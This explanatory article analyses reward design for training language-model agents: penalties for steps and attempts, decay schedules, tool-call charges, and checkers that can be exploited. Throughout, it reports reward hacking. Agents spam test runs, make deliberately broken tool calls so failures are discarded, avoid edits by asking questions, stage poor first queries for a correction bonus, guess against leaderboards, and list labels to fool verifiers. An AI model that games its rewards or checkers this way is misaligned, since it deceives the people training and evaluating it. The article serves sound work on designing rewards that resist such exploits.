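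Li and Shi base their rules for penalties on the inaction trap described earlier, in which an agent stops acting to avoid penalties. The penalty should apply to a specific action and never to a lack of progress, since an agent that does nothing takes no unproductive steps. The outcome reward must remain the main reason to act. They also recommend a matching credit for the correct action. The agent must be able to reach that action early in training, so they begin with a few demonstrations.

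That credit brings back some of the risk the penalties were supposed to avoid. In another experiment, Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model on real bugs that it almost never solved. They rewarded running tests and making edits, and penalised editing without testing and rerunning a failed command. Test runs rose to 7.6 per episode in one training run and 12.9 in the other, but the agent still solved nothing. Li and Shi describe this as better engineering discipline, but acknowledge that rewarding test runs would be expected to increase them. They base their claim instead on a drop in the penalised behaviours, a drop that the credit did not directly reward.

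The Stanford controller also ran many more tests and solved nothing, and the researchers called this an exploit. A designer can't use the number of test runs to decide between the two interpretations. They would need to know how many runs followed a meaningful change to the code, and whether the agent's next edit depended on the result.

Li and Shi also warn against letting a model decide when to apply a penalty. On a customer-service task, they compared penalties triggered by a fixed rule with penalties triggered by the agent's own judgement of whether it had broken the rule. The agent identified every violation, and about 6% of its reports were false alarms. It still averaged 0.94 violations per episode when trained with its own judgement, compared with 0.38 when trained with the fixed rule. Average success was 33% with the rule and zero with the agent's judgement. However, there were only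 three runs, and the 47-point spread under the rule is what we would see if one run succeeded completely and two failed.

Fixed rules can also do harm if they have little to do with success. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before a risky call led the agent to stop making those calls, and its performance collapsed. Rules taken from the airline's procedures avoided the collapse but did no better than the outcome reward alone.

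### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy closes some loopholes and leaves others open. Suppose the code-fixing agent earns 1 for solving the task, and consider three episodes:

- **Repair:** the agent makes a wrong edit, runs the tests, makes the right edit, runs the tests again and submits a correct patch.
- **Spam:** it runs the tests nine times on the original code, then submits a correct patch without testing it.
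- **Cosmetic edits:** it renames a variable and runs the tests, does this ten times, and never fixes the bug.

The table shows what each episode earns if every rewarded or penalised test run is worth 0.1.

| Rule for test runs | Repair | Spam | Cosmetic edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for every run | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Pay once per episode | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Pay once after each edit | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
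| Pay for every run, only if the task succeeds | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Pay when more tests pass than ever before | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Penalise repeated runs on unchanged code | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Rewarding a test run only once per episode is the simplest protection against long loops, because it limits the total reward from testing. However, it still rewards a useless first run and gives the agent no reason to test again after a change. Rewarding one run after each edit gives the agent that reason, but it can then earn as much from ten cosmetic edits as from solving the task.

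Giving rewards only if the task succeeds prevents an agent from earning reward through activity alone. In a theorem-proving experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, Li and Shi compared five ways of rewarding steps, with three runs each. Crediting progress only if the proof was eventually completed gave the most consistent results. But training also avoided collapse in all three runs that credited any valid step, so a reward that looks easy to exploit does not always lead to collapse.

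This remedy gives no signal when every episode fails, although providing one in that case was the main reason for adding step rewards. It also still rewards spam in episodes that succeed, where nine pointless runs earn more than two useful ones. Wang and colleagues avoid the first problem by allowing stage rewards in groups where every episode fails, but they then need the repetition penalties to keep agents from exploiting those rewards.

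A reward for changing the state depends on what the agent's actions achieved, and it works well when a program can measure partial progress. In theorem proving, the proof checker can count the remaining goals, and Li and Shi rewarded the agent each time that number fell. With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 under the outcome reward. Both versions eventually solved nearly everything, so the benefit was faster learning.

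Software repair offers fewer intermediate states to reward. Two thirds of the 48 real bugs that Li and Shi examined had only one failing test, so the share of tests passed gave no more information than the final result. For the rest, they sampled 156 episodes from the 30-billion-parameter model, and none made any failing test pass, so rewarding progress would have had no effect for those bugs. A designer can check for this by running the untrained agent a few dozen times.

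Rewarding the agent only when it passes more tests than its previous best keeps it from getting extra reward by breaking the code and repairing it. The agent must also be unable to edit the tests, or it can raise the number that pass by weakening them.

Penalising repeated runs is the only rule in the table that makes spam clearly worse than repair. However, it does not reward useful testing, and an agent can evade it by changing something trivial between runs. Cosmetic edits and giving up immediately also both earn 0. The penalty may still be enough for an agent that already succeeds fairly often, because the outcome reward gives it a reason to work and it only needs to be discouraged from wasting runs.

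If a code-fixing agent rarely succeeds, its designer could reward each new highest number of passing tests and penalise repeated runs on unchanged code. The maximum total reward for steps should stay well below the reward for solving the task. The designer can check this by multiplying the maximum reward per step by the maximum number of steps. In the Stanford reward, new tests alone could earn 0.15 × 20 = 3, three times the reward for finishing. Keeping the total below 1 makes every success score higher than any failure, but the agent still has an incentive to collect step rewards when all the episodes in a group fail. Group normalisation enlarges the remaining differences in reward, so the rewarded steps must still be hard to fake.

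## Charging for late success and limiting attempts

A success-only reward gives an agent with several attempts little reason to be careful on the early ones. Designers usually respond with per-attempt decay, an attempt penalty or an attempt budget. All three discourage wasted attempts, but they have different effects on an agent that has just failed and can either try again or give up.

### When another attempt is worth making

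Suppose solving the task earns *R*, and another attempt subtracts *c* from the reward whether or not it works and succeeds with probability *p*. If it is the last attempt, trying changes the expected reward by *pR* − *c*, so the agent does better to try than to give up when *pR* is greater than *c*. If reviewing a patch takes an engineer ten minutes and a working fix saves three hours, *c*/*R* is 10/180, so an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 6%.

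When more attempts remain, a failure can also be useful for what it reveals. Let *V* be the expected reward from continuing after another failure, or zero if the agent would then give up. The condition becomes

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*V* > *c*.

Suppose *R* = 1, *c* = 0.1, and the code-fixing agent has a patch with only a 5% chance of passing. If it fails, the failure will expose the cause of the bug and give the next patch a 60% chance. The next patch would be worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the left-hand side is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, which is greater than *c*. The agent should therefore submit the unlikely patch, though it would not be worth submitting as a last attempt, since 0.05 is less than *c*. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the condition reduces to *pR* > *c* again, however many attempts remain.

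Decay changes how much the agent gains from getting the earlier attempts right, but it never gives the agent a reason to stop. A success on attempt *t* earns *R*γ^(*t*−1), where γ is the decay factor, and a failure earns nothing, so another attempt always raises the expected reward if it has any chance of passing. The agent will therefore use every attempt it has on a bug it can't fix, so designers normally combine decay with a budget.

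### How a penalty teaches early surrender

Suppose each patch for a hard bug has a 5% chance of passing, and the agent can submit up to four. The table compares the expected rewards for giving up after one failure and for using all four attempts if necessary.

| Reward schedule | Give up after one failure | Use all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Reward halves with each attempt | 0.05 | 0.09 |
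| 0.1 off per extra attempt, successes only | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 off per extra attempt, all episodes | 0.05 | −0.09 |

When the penalty also applies to failed episodes, the agent earns more by giving up, so it solves 5% of such bugs instead of 19%. The penalty does no harm on a bug that each patch fixes 60% of the time, because another attempt there is worth 0.5 on average. The penalty therefore makes the agent give up on the tasks where it most needs practice.

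Early in training, the agent has a low chance of success on most tasks. If it learns to give up on them, it produces fewer late successes to learn from, so its chances can stay low. The inaction trap described earlier makes this worse when every episode in a group fails.

The simplest remedy is to reduce the reward for late successes and leave failures at zero, as in the third row. A designer who also wants to penalize failures can start doing so once the agent succeeds regularly. The problem also disappears if the agent can't end an episode early. Every failed episode then uses the whole budget and receives the same penalty, so the agent can't earn more by giving up than by continuing to try.

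Designers sometimes want an agent to give up. Kalyan and Andrews (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, trained an agent to answer questions by searching Singapore court judgments, where a made-up answer is worse than none. A correct answer with proper citations earned between 1 and 2, with more for fewer searches and turns. "I don't know" earned between 0 and 1, a wrong answer between −1 and 0, and an error that prevented a tool from running between −2 and −1. If *p* is the probability that the agent's answer is correct and properly cited, and each reward is at the middle of its range, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when 1.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) > 0.5, or *p* > 0.5.

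The bonus for short searches applied only within the score range for correct answers, so a quick wrong answer could never score higher than a slow correct one. The bonus also didn't stop the agent from searching longer when that helped. Training raised the average number of turns from 3.7 to 6.2 and accuracy from 53% to 85%.

### Charges that suppress useful tool calls

Penalizing tool calls involves the same comparison between the penalty and the gain in reward. Srinivasan, in *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford course report, tested this in a setting where the value of each tool is known. The agent was a network of about 6,000 parameters, far simpler than a language model. Its tasks required a calculation, a look-up or both. Without tools, it answered correctly about 90% of the time on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. With the right tools, it was nearly always correct,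 so tools raised its expected reward by about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. Srinivasan varied the penalty per call and applied it whether or not the final answer was right.

| Charge per call | Calls, easy tasks | Calls, medium tasks | Calls, hard tasks | Accuracy, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 98.2% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 97.5% |
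| 0.30 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 92.5% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 72.7% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53.5% |

The agent followed the break-even rule closely. About three tasks in ten needed two calls. At a charge of 0.30 per call, one call is worthwhile on a medium task, but two are not, because their combined charge of 0.60 exceeds their value. An agent that makes only worthwhile calls would average about 0.7 calls per medium task, and the trained agent averaged 0.71. At a charge of 0.50, the same calculation gives about 0.7 calls per hard task, and the trained agent averaged 0.68.

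A charge of half the reward for success cut accuracy on hard tasks from 100% to 67%. Srinivasan found the best balance between accuracy and number of calls at a charge of 0.10. However, the measure of balance also subtracted 0.1 per call, so the best charge was bound to be close to that. A designer has to decide how much each call should count against accuracy before an experiment like this can identify the right charge.

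The charge mattered only because the agent could often solve tasks without tools. When Srinivasan made one correct tool call necessary and sufficient, the agent made one call per task at every charge up to 0.5 and stopped calling tools at a charge of 1.

Srinivasan also tried hard limits on calls. An agent that could see how many calls it had left kept about 98.5% accuracy with a limit of two or more, but only 87.3% with a limit of one, because some tasks needed two calls.

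The network could easily learn the value of its tools because they always worked and their results needed no interpretation. A language model that can't yet use a failing test result gains little from running tests. If the designer penalizes test runs from the start, the agent may stop running tests before it learns to use them.

A fixed charge also treats a short task and a long one alike. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses a charge that grows more slowly as the episode gets longer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of its coding agent and gives the formula

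*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)).

Here *x* is a weighted sum of the tokens, tool calls and turns in the episode, and *k* and *q* set the curvature. If we choose *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5 for easy arithmetic, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + *x*) − 1). The first three units of effort then add 2 to the penalty, while going from 99 units to 102 adds only 0.3. Cursor reasons that users notice a few extra calls on a simple request but not on a job that takes hundreds. However, the penalty for each further step is very small once an agent is stuck in a long loop, so a limit is still necessary.

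### Constant, linear and exponential schedules

An agent that repeats a failed answer wastes its attempts, whatever penalty the designer sets for using them. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on single attempts. They asked it to try again after each wrong answer to a mathematics question, up to five attempts in total. In nearly 70% of the cases where all five failed, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

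They found a similar pattern in models that other groups had trained. Reinforcement learning lowered the share of distinct answers from 78.0% to 65.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They say this happens because single-attempt training concentrates the model's probability on a few answers. If the model's earlier answers don't affect its later ones, two answers match with probability at least e^(−*H*), where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are. At an entropy of 0.2, this minimum is 82%.

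They trained the model with several attempts and also subtracted the repetition penalty described earlier. The share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training. The penalty may not account for all of this rise, because practice with "try again" messages also gives the model a reason to change its answer.

More varied answers don't always mean better reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the 3-billion-parameter model got 66.8% right within five attempts when trained on single attempts, and 85.2% when trained on five. Elimination alone could explain this gain, because five attempts are enough to try every option.

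They also compared three reward schedules for success on a given attempt:

| Schedule | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear decay | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Exponential decay | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |

All three led to similar success rates, but the model used roughly 10% fewer attempts with exponential decay. Episodes ended only with a correct answer or at the limit, so the model must have saved attempts by finding correct answers sooner, not by giving up. Liu and colleagues suggest that exponential decay encourages the model to think more carefully before it answers, but the number of attempts can't confirm this.

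The result is mildly encouraging for decay, which made the model somewhat more efficient with no visible drawback. The constant schedule did no obvious damage either. An experiment with database queries turned out very differently.

### A text-to-SQL agent trained without decay

*Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had up to four attempts per question, and the episode ended when its query returned the same result as a reference query. After each failure, a program compared the structure of the two queries and reported errors to the model, such as a missing join between tables or grouping by the wrong column.

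The reward for an episode is the sum of four terms.

| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | 0.5 if the final response follows the required format |
| Execution | 0.5 if the first and last queries both run, 0.25 if only the last runs, −0.25 if only the first runs, 0 if neither does |
| Success | 2 on the first attempt, halving with each later attempt; 0 for failure |
| Progress | The increase in similarity to the reference from first query to last, or −0.25 if there is no increase |

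Similarity runs from 0 to 1. It is the average of a structural score, which compares the parts of the two queries, and a lexical score, which compares pairs of neighbouring words.

In the tests, the models had one attempt and received no feedback. Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote over eight samples for each question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly on BIRD and Spider, two standard benchmarks.

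| Version | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.3% | 79.7% |
| Full method | 64.3% | 87.1% |
| Training on single attempts | 61.2% | 84.8% |
| No execution term | 63.1% | 86.5% |
| No structural similarity | 61.6% | 85.5% |
| No lexical similarity | 62.1% | 85.9% |
| No decay | 47.5% | 61.3% |

Removing the decay lowered scores by 16.8 points on BIRD and 25.8 on Spider, leaving the model worse than before training, while removing any other part lowered them by at most about three points. Without the decay, the training reward still kept rising, and the average number of attempts fell at first, then climbed back to a high level.

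Zhang and colleagues explain that without decay, late corrections earn as much as early ones, so the model relies on feedback and neglects its first query. Their published formula suggests that a late correction can even earn more than a correct first query. A correct first query is also the last, so similarity doesn't increase and the progress term is −0.25, which makes the total 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 − 0.25 = 2.75. If the model instead fails first with a query that runs, then succeeds after raising similarity by Δ, it avoids that deduction and also earns Δ.

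| First success | Total with decay | Total without decay |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Second attempt | 2 + Δ | 3 + Δ |
| Third attempt | 1.5 + Δ | 3 + Δ |
| Fourth attempt | 1.25 + Δ | 3 + Δ |

Without decay, any correction that brings the query closer to the reference earns at least 0.25 more reward than getting it right the first time. The experiment therefore compared decay with a correction bonus, not with equal rewards for early and late success. Under that bonus, the model could get the most reward by starting with a poor query. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it wrote poor queries on purpose, but that would explain why it did worse than the untrained model.

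With decay, a staged failure can still earn more than the 2.75 for an immediate success, but only if the second query is correct and Δ is above 0.75. For example, the model could first submit a query that only returns the number 1, then submit the reference query word for word. If the reference has joins, filters, grouping and ordering, the published scoring rules give a Δ above 0.8, so the total is above 2.8 and staging earns slightly more. For a simple query on one table, Δ is about 0.7, so staging earns less. A correct query is rarely identical to the reference, which lowers Δ further. If the first query doesn't run, the model loses 0.25 on the execution term, so the total can at most equal 2.75.

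The margin is narrow, but it can still affect training because the trainer divides by the group's reward spread. Anyone who copies this reward would do better to exempt immediate successes from the −0.25 deduction. Those successes would then earn 3, and no staged failure can earn more than that while the decay is in place.

The schedule can also rank some failures above some successes. A failed episode whose queries all run earns 1 + Δ, so it earns 1.5 if its last query is much closer to the reference than its first (Δ = 0.5). A success on the fourth attempt with Δ = 0.2 earns 1.45.

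The feedback and the test also contributed to the size of the collapse. In training, the diagnoses came from the reference query, so the model could submit a rough query and learn which parts to change. Training without decay rewarded it for using this help and gave it little reason to learn to write a correct query without it. The test allowed only one attempt and gave no diagnosis. A test with four attempts and the same diagnoses would probably have shown a much smaller loss, or none, but it would not have reflected real use, because nobody who already has the reference query needs the model to write one.

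### When late success should earn the full reward

To encourage exploration, Chung and colleagues gave the full reward for a correct answer on any attempt. Unlike the SQL model, their model did not lose first-attempt accuracy. This is partly because they gave no bonus for improvement, gave only pass-or-fail feedback, and allowed a single attempt on some questions, which made the model practise answering without a second chance.

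Equal rewards make sense if the deployed agent will be able to retry with the same kind of feedback and a failed attempt does little harm. This is true of a coding agent that can run a project's own tests without limit. Decay is the better choice if users will see the first answer, if each failed attempt takes up their time, or if the training feedback reveals information the agent won't get in deployment. In the last case, the designer could also remove the extra information from the feedback.

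A decay factor can reward early success while preserving much of the benefit of exploration. In the earlier example, the code-fixing agent could start with a cautious patch (a 40% chance of passing, then 50% on the retry) or an adventurous one (30%, then 70%). With a decay factor of γ, the expected rewards are 0.4 + 0.3γ and 0.3 + 0.49γ, so the adventurous patch earns more when γ is above 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. A factor of 0.8 still favours the adventurous patch, which leads to more solutions, by 0.69 to 0.64. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used a factor of 0.5, which is just below the threshold.

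A designer can set the factor γ by asking how much a solution on the second attempt is worth to the user compared with one on the first. If it is worth 90% as much, γ should be 0.9. This works only if the trainer preserves the size of the difference between the two rewards. Cursor avoids the distortion described earlier by not dividing by the group's spread.

### How many attempts to allow in training

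Allowing more attempts per episode gives a weak agent more successes to learn from. In the earlier example, where the agent had one attempt with a 2% chance of success, 85% of groups of eight episodes contained only failures. With four independent attempts per episode, that share falls to 52%. The gain is smaller if the agent tends to repeat its failed answers.

Liu and colleagues trained models with limits of one, five and ten attempts, then tested each with a limit of five. At their best, the models trained with five or ten attempts had success rates more than 6% higher, in relative terms, than the model trained with one. Training with ten attempts brought no significant gain over five. The models trained with several attempts also did better when the test allowed only one. Zhang and colleagues found that their SQL model's accuracy rose as the training limit increased from one to four,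 but fell at higher limits. They suggest that a long record of old queries and feedback distracts the model or leads it to change things that were right.

A limit that is too tight can prevent learning altogether. Kalyan and Andrews trained a second version of their legal search agent with only two turns per question. This limit applies to turns of searching and reading, not to submitted answers, but it restricts how often the agent can succeed, just as a limit on answers does. Without the limit, the share of episodes that cited the correct document rose from about 40% to 85% over 300 training steps. With it, the share stayed between 10% and 15%, because the agent reached correct answers too rarely for the trainer to have useful differences to compare.

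They also tested the successful agent with limits from one to ten turns. It kept improving up to ten, whereas the untrained model stopped improving after six. The agent beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, when both had more turns, but did worse than it with fewer than five. An agent trained with plenty of turns may depend on having them. If the deployed agent will face a low limit, the designer can start training with a high one and lower it as the success rate rises or, as Chung and colleagues did, vary the limit between episodes and tell the agent what it is.

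Attempts also give the agent information about the checker, so a number of attempts that is good for learning may be too many if the agent can defeat the checker by guessing.

### How agents avoid the charge

When a penalty depends on how many times an agent does something, the agent can often lower the count without doing less work. If each tool call subtracts 0.05 from the reward, the code-fixing agent can put ten shell commands into one script and lose 0.05 instead of 0.5. This saves time if the commands don't depend on each other. But if the agent has to choose all ten before it sees any output, it can't use the first result to decide what to do next.

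In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) designed a reward for a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out a security task on Linux test machines. They point out that an agent can make fewer tool calls by combining several operations into one command. They didn't measure how often this happens, but they chose to charge for the time the model and its tools took, which combining operations doesn't necessarily reduce. Time also depends on how busy the servers are, so they capped the charge for each call.

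Their reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Saving time or rounds earns a bonus only if the episode succeeds. A round is one model response and all its tool calls, so several parallel calls count as one round. They compared a bonus for using few rounds with a bonus for taking little time, and measured success within 20 rounds on test scenarios whose details the agent had not seen in training.

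| Reward | Best checkpoint | After 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 90% | 75% |
| With time bonus | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 87% | 79% |

The round bonus made the agent faster. At the best checkpoints, it succeeded within five rounds 80% of the time, compared with 50% under the success-only reward. But by the end of training it was less reliable on new scenarios. Normann and colleagues observed that agents trained with the round bonus often tried familiar solutions in their first round, before looking for evidence that those solutions would work. They suggest this shortcut transfers poorly to unfamiliar machines.

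Each figure comes from 100 test runs, so a single eight-point gap could be due to chance, but adding the round bonus lowered the final result by eight points in both comparisons. The bonuses also differed in size, with the round bonus adding as much as 1 and the time bonus at most 0.1, and Normann and colleagues did not try other weights. The experiment is a warning about large speed bonuses, but it doesn't establish that counting time is safer than counting rounds.

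Cursor's penalty counts tokens, tool calls and turns together, so an agent can't escape it just by moving work from one to another. Cursor reports that the model learned to make several tool calls in parallel, which it considers more efficient. It also saw the model start using only the terminal and writing long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor doesn't say whether the penalty caused either behaviour, but it adds further rewards to the training when such behaviours appear.

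Agents can also avoid a penalty by causing an episode to be discarded from training. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a case from Cursor's training on real user sessions. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make a broken call deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, and never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by keeping such examples and treating the broken calls as negative.

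Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a discarded episode has no effect. An honest attempt with a 20% chance of success earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the agent does better by making a broken call, which gets the episode discarded and earns nothing. Training can't directly reinforce a discarded episode, but when it makes ordinary attempts at a hard task less likely, everything else the model might write becomes more likely, including broken calls.

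The same problem can arise whenever a trainer discards episodes, for example after a timeout or a crash in the test environment. If the code-fixing agent could have caused the crash, the safest choice is to score the episode as a failure. Scoring infrastructure faults as failures would add noise, so the designer should discard an episode only when the agent could not have caused the fault, and track how the share of discarded episodes changes during training.

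Jackson and colleagues also describe a less obvious way to avoid punishment. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. Asking is often sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favoured going back to editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward. For the code-fixing agent, a similar check would record how often episodes end without a patch, separately for easy and hard bugs. If this becomes more common on bugs the agent used to fix, the penalty for failed attempts is probably too high.

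## Preventing answers from being guessed against a checker

Every verdict from a checker gives the agent some information about the right answer. When only a few answers are plausible, the agent can find the right one by elimination. How well a limit or penalty on retries prevents this depends on the number of plausible answers and on how much each verdict reveals.

### The odds of a blind guess

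If a task has *m* equally likely answers and an agent can submit *k* different ones, its chance of guessing the correct answer is *k*/*m*. With four attempts, it will always answer a four-option question correctly. With five attempts, it will guess a whole number from 1 to 1,000 correctly 0.5% of the time. An agent that knows which answers are more likely can do better by trying those first.

Per-attempt decay makes guessing less rewarding, but several guesses still earn more than a single guess. If the reward halves with each attempt, four guesses at four options earn (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125)/4 ≈ 0.47 on average, compared with 0.25 for one guess. Because the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … never reaches 2, guessing among *m* possible answers earns less than 2/*m* on average, however many attempts the agent has. With 1,000 possible answers and 1,000 attempts, the average reward is less than 0.002,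 whereas a success-only reward would give the guesser 1.

To make guessing unprofitable, the designer has to penalise wrong answers, including the first. Suppose success earns 1, each rejected attempt subtracts *c*, and giving up without an attempt earns 0. An agent that guesses up to *k* times reaches its *j*th rejection with probability (*m* − *j*)/*m*. Adding these up gives an average of *k* − *k*(*k* + 1)/(2*m*) rejections, so the expected reward is

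*k*/*m* − *c*(*k* − *k*(*k* + 1)/(2*m*)).

This is negative when *c* > 2/(2*m* − *k* − 1).

| Possible answers | Attempts allowed | Success by guessing | Penalty at which guessing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.001 |

A penalty of 0.67 would also discourage honest work, because on its last attempt an agent would do better to give up unless its answer had at least a 40% chance of being right. For questions with few options, it is better to allow only one attempt or to ask for an answer that the agent can't pick from a list. With 1,000 possible answers, the penalty needed is too small to affect honest retries much, provided the trainer doesn't enlarge it by dividing by the spread of the group's rewards.

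### Verdicts that reveal too much

These odds apply only if a rejection rules out a single answer. If the checker also reports whether a guessed number is too high or too low, five guesses can cover 31 numbers instead of five, because the agent can use each reply to halve the remaining range. The agent's chance of finding a number between 1 and 1,000 then rises from 0.5% to 3.1%, and with ten guesses it always succeeds.

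Partial scores can reveal even more. Suppose a program must give the correct yes-or-no output on each of 20 hidden tests. If the checker only accepts or rejects the whole set, the agent may have to try more than a million combinations. If the checker reports how many tests passed, the agent can submit any 20 outputs, then change one at a time and see whether the count rises or falls. It can then get every output right in at most 21 submissions without solving the problem.

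Machine-learning competitions have the same weakness. Participants submit predictions for a test set's hidden labels, and a public leaderboard shows what share of each submission is correct. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works with far fewer submissions than there are labels. The participant submits random lists of labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each label.

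For example, suppose the five hidden labels are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and a participant submits four random lists.

| List | Labels | Score on an ordinary leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 60% |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 60% |
| C | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 60% |
| D | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 40% |
| Majority of A, B and C | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 80% |

The participant discards D because of its low score. Each of the other lists is right slightly more often than chance, and their mistakes fall on different labels, so the majority vote corrects most of them. The 80% does not measure skill, because the participant never looked at the test examples.

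Blum and Hardt prove that this attack can inflate the score at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of hidden labels. Quadrupling the submissions therefore roughly doubles the inflation. For 4,000 yes-or-no labels, a normal approximation gives the following figures.

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority of those above 50% | Accuracy on new labels |
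|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% | 50% |

### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, compares each submission with the participant's best so far. If the new one is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows its score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it shows the old best score. In the small example, lists A, B, C and D would all get 60%, so the participant could no longer tell that D was worse than the others and should be left out of the vote.

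Without a margin, the agent in the example with 20 hidden tests could still work out the answers one at a time, because every new record would be reported. If changing an output produced a record, the change was right, and if not, the old output was right. With a margin of three tests, changing a single output would never produce a visible improvement. The reward suggested earlier for agents that rarely succeed, which is given for each new highest number of passing tests, has no such margin, so it should depend on tests whose expected outputs the agent can't simply copy into its program.

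The Ladder works because records become rarer as the best score rises. Among *k* random lists, only about log *k* set a new record, and the participant learns almost nothing from the rest. Blum and Hardt show that with a suitable margin, the error stays within a constant multiple of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), where *n* is the number of labels, even if the participant chooses each submission after seeing the previous results. With 4,000 labels, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this bound by only about 13%, whereas √*k* grows more than 30-fold.

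"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" tests a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin from the statistical uncertainty in the difference between two submissions. The test used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The ordinary leaderboard soon gave a list combined from random guesses a score far better than chance, while the Ladder's error stayed small, at about the level that the luck of the best random list would explain. The paper also recalculates the rankings of a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. That competition had shown little overfitting, so this result mainly indicates that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants.

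The protection weakens when one participant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several copies of an agent that share their results have the same advantage, so the designer should apply one Ladder to all the copies together.

Showing only new best results is also risky without a strict limit on submissions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) tested attacks of up to 32,768 submissions on such leaderboards. On the Open LLM leaderboard, the attacker reached an undeserved first place on the reused test data in 61% of trials when only total scores were shown, and in every trial when separate results for each task were shown.

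### Listing the examples instead of stating the rule

An agent can also exploit a checker on its first attempt, without guessing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles that describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if every train gets the right label.

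Some models listed the labels, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". The checker accepted these lists because they matched the examples, although they would be useless for any other train. Other answers looked more like rules but named individual cars, for example "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

Helff and colleagues exposed these shortcuts by renaming all the trains and cars, keeping properties such as colour the same, and rechecking the model's original answer. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if the checker accepts it before the renaming and rejects it afterwards.

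Each model gave one answer to each of 1,000 puzzles in four difficulty groups. The table covers the hardest 250. An answer that passes the original checker is either a real rule or a shortcut, so the last column is the sum of the other two.

| Model | Real rule | Shortcut | Accepted by the original checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
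| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2% | 0% | 2% |

With the original checker alone, GPT-5 nano would have looked much better than GPT-5, even though nano found a real rule for only 3% of these puzzles. Over all 1,000 puzzles, nano gave 368 shortcuts, compared with four for GPT-5. More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini gave none at low effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort.

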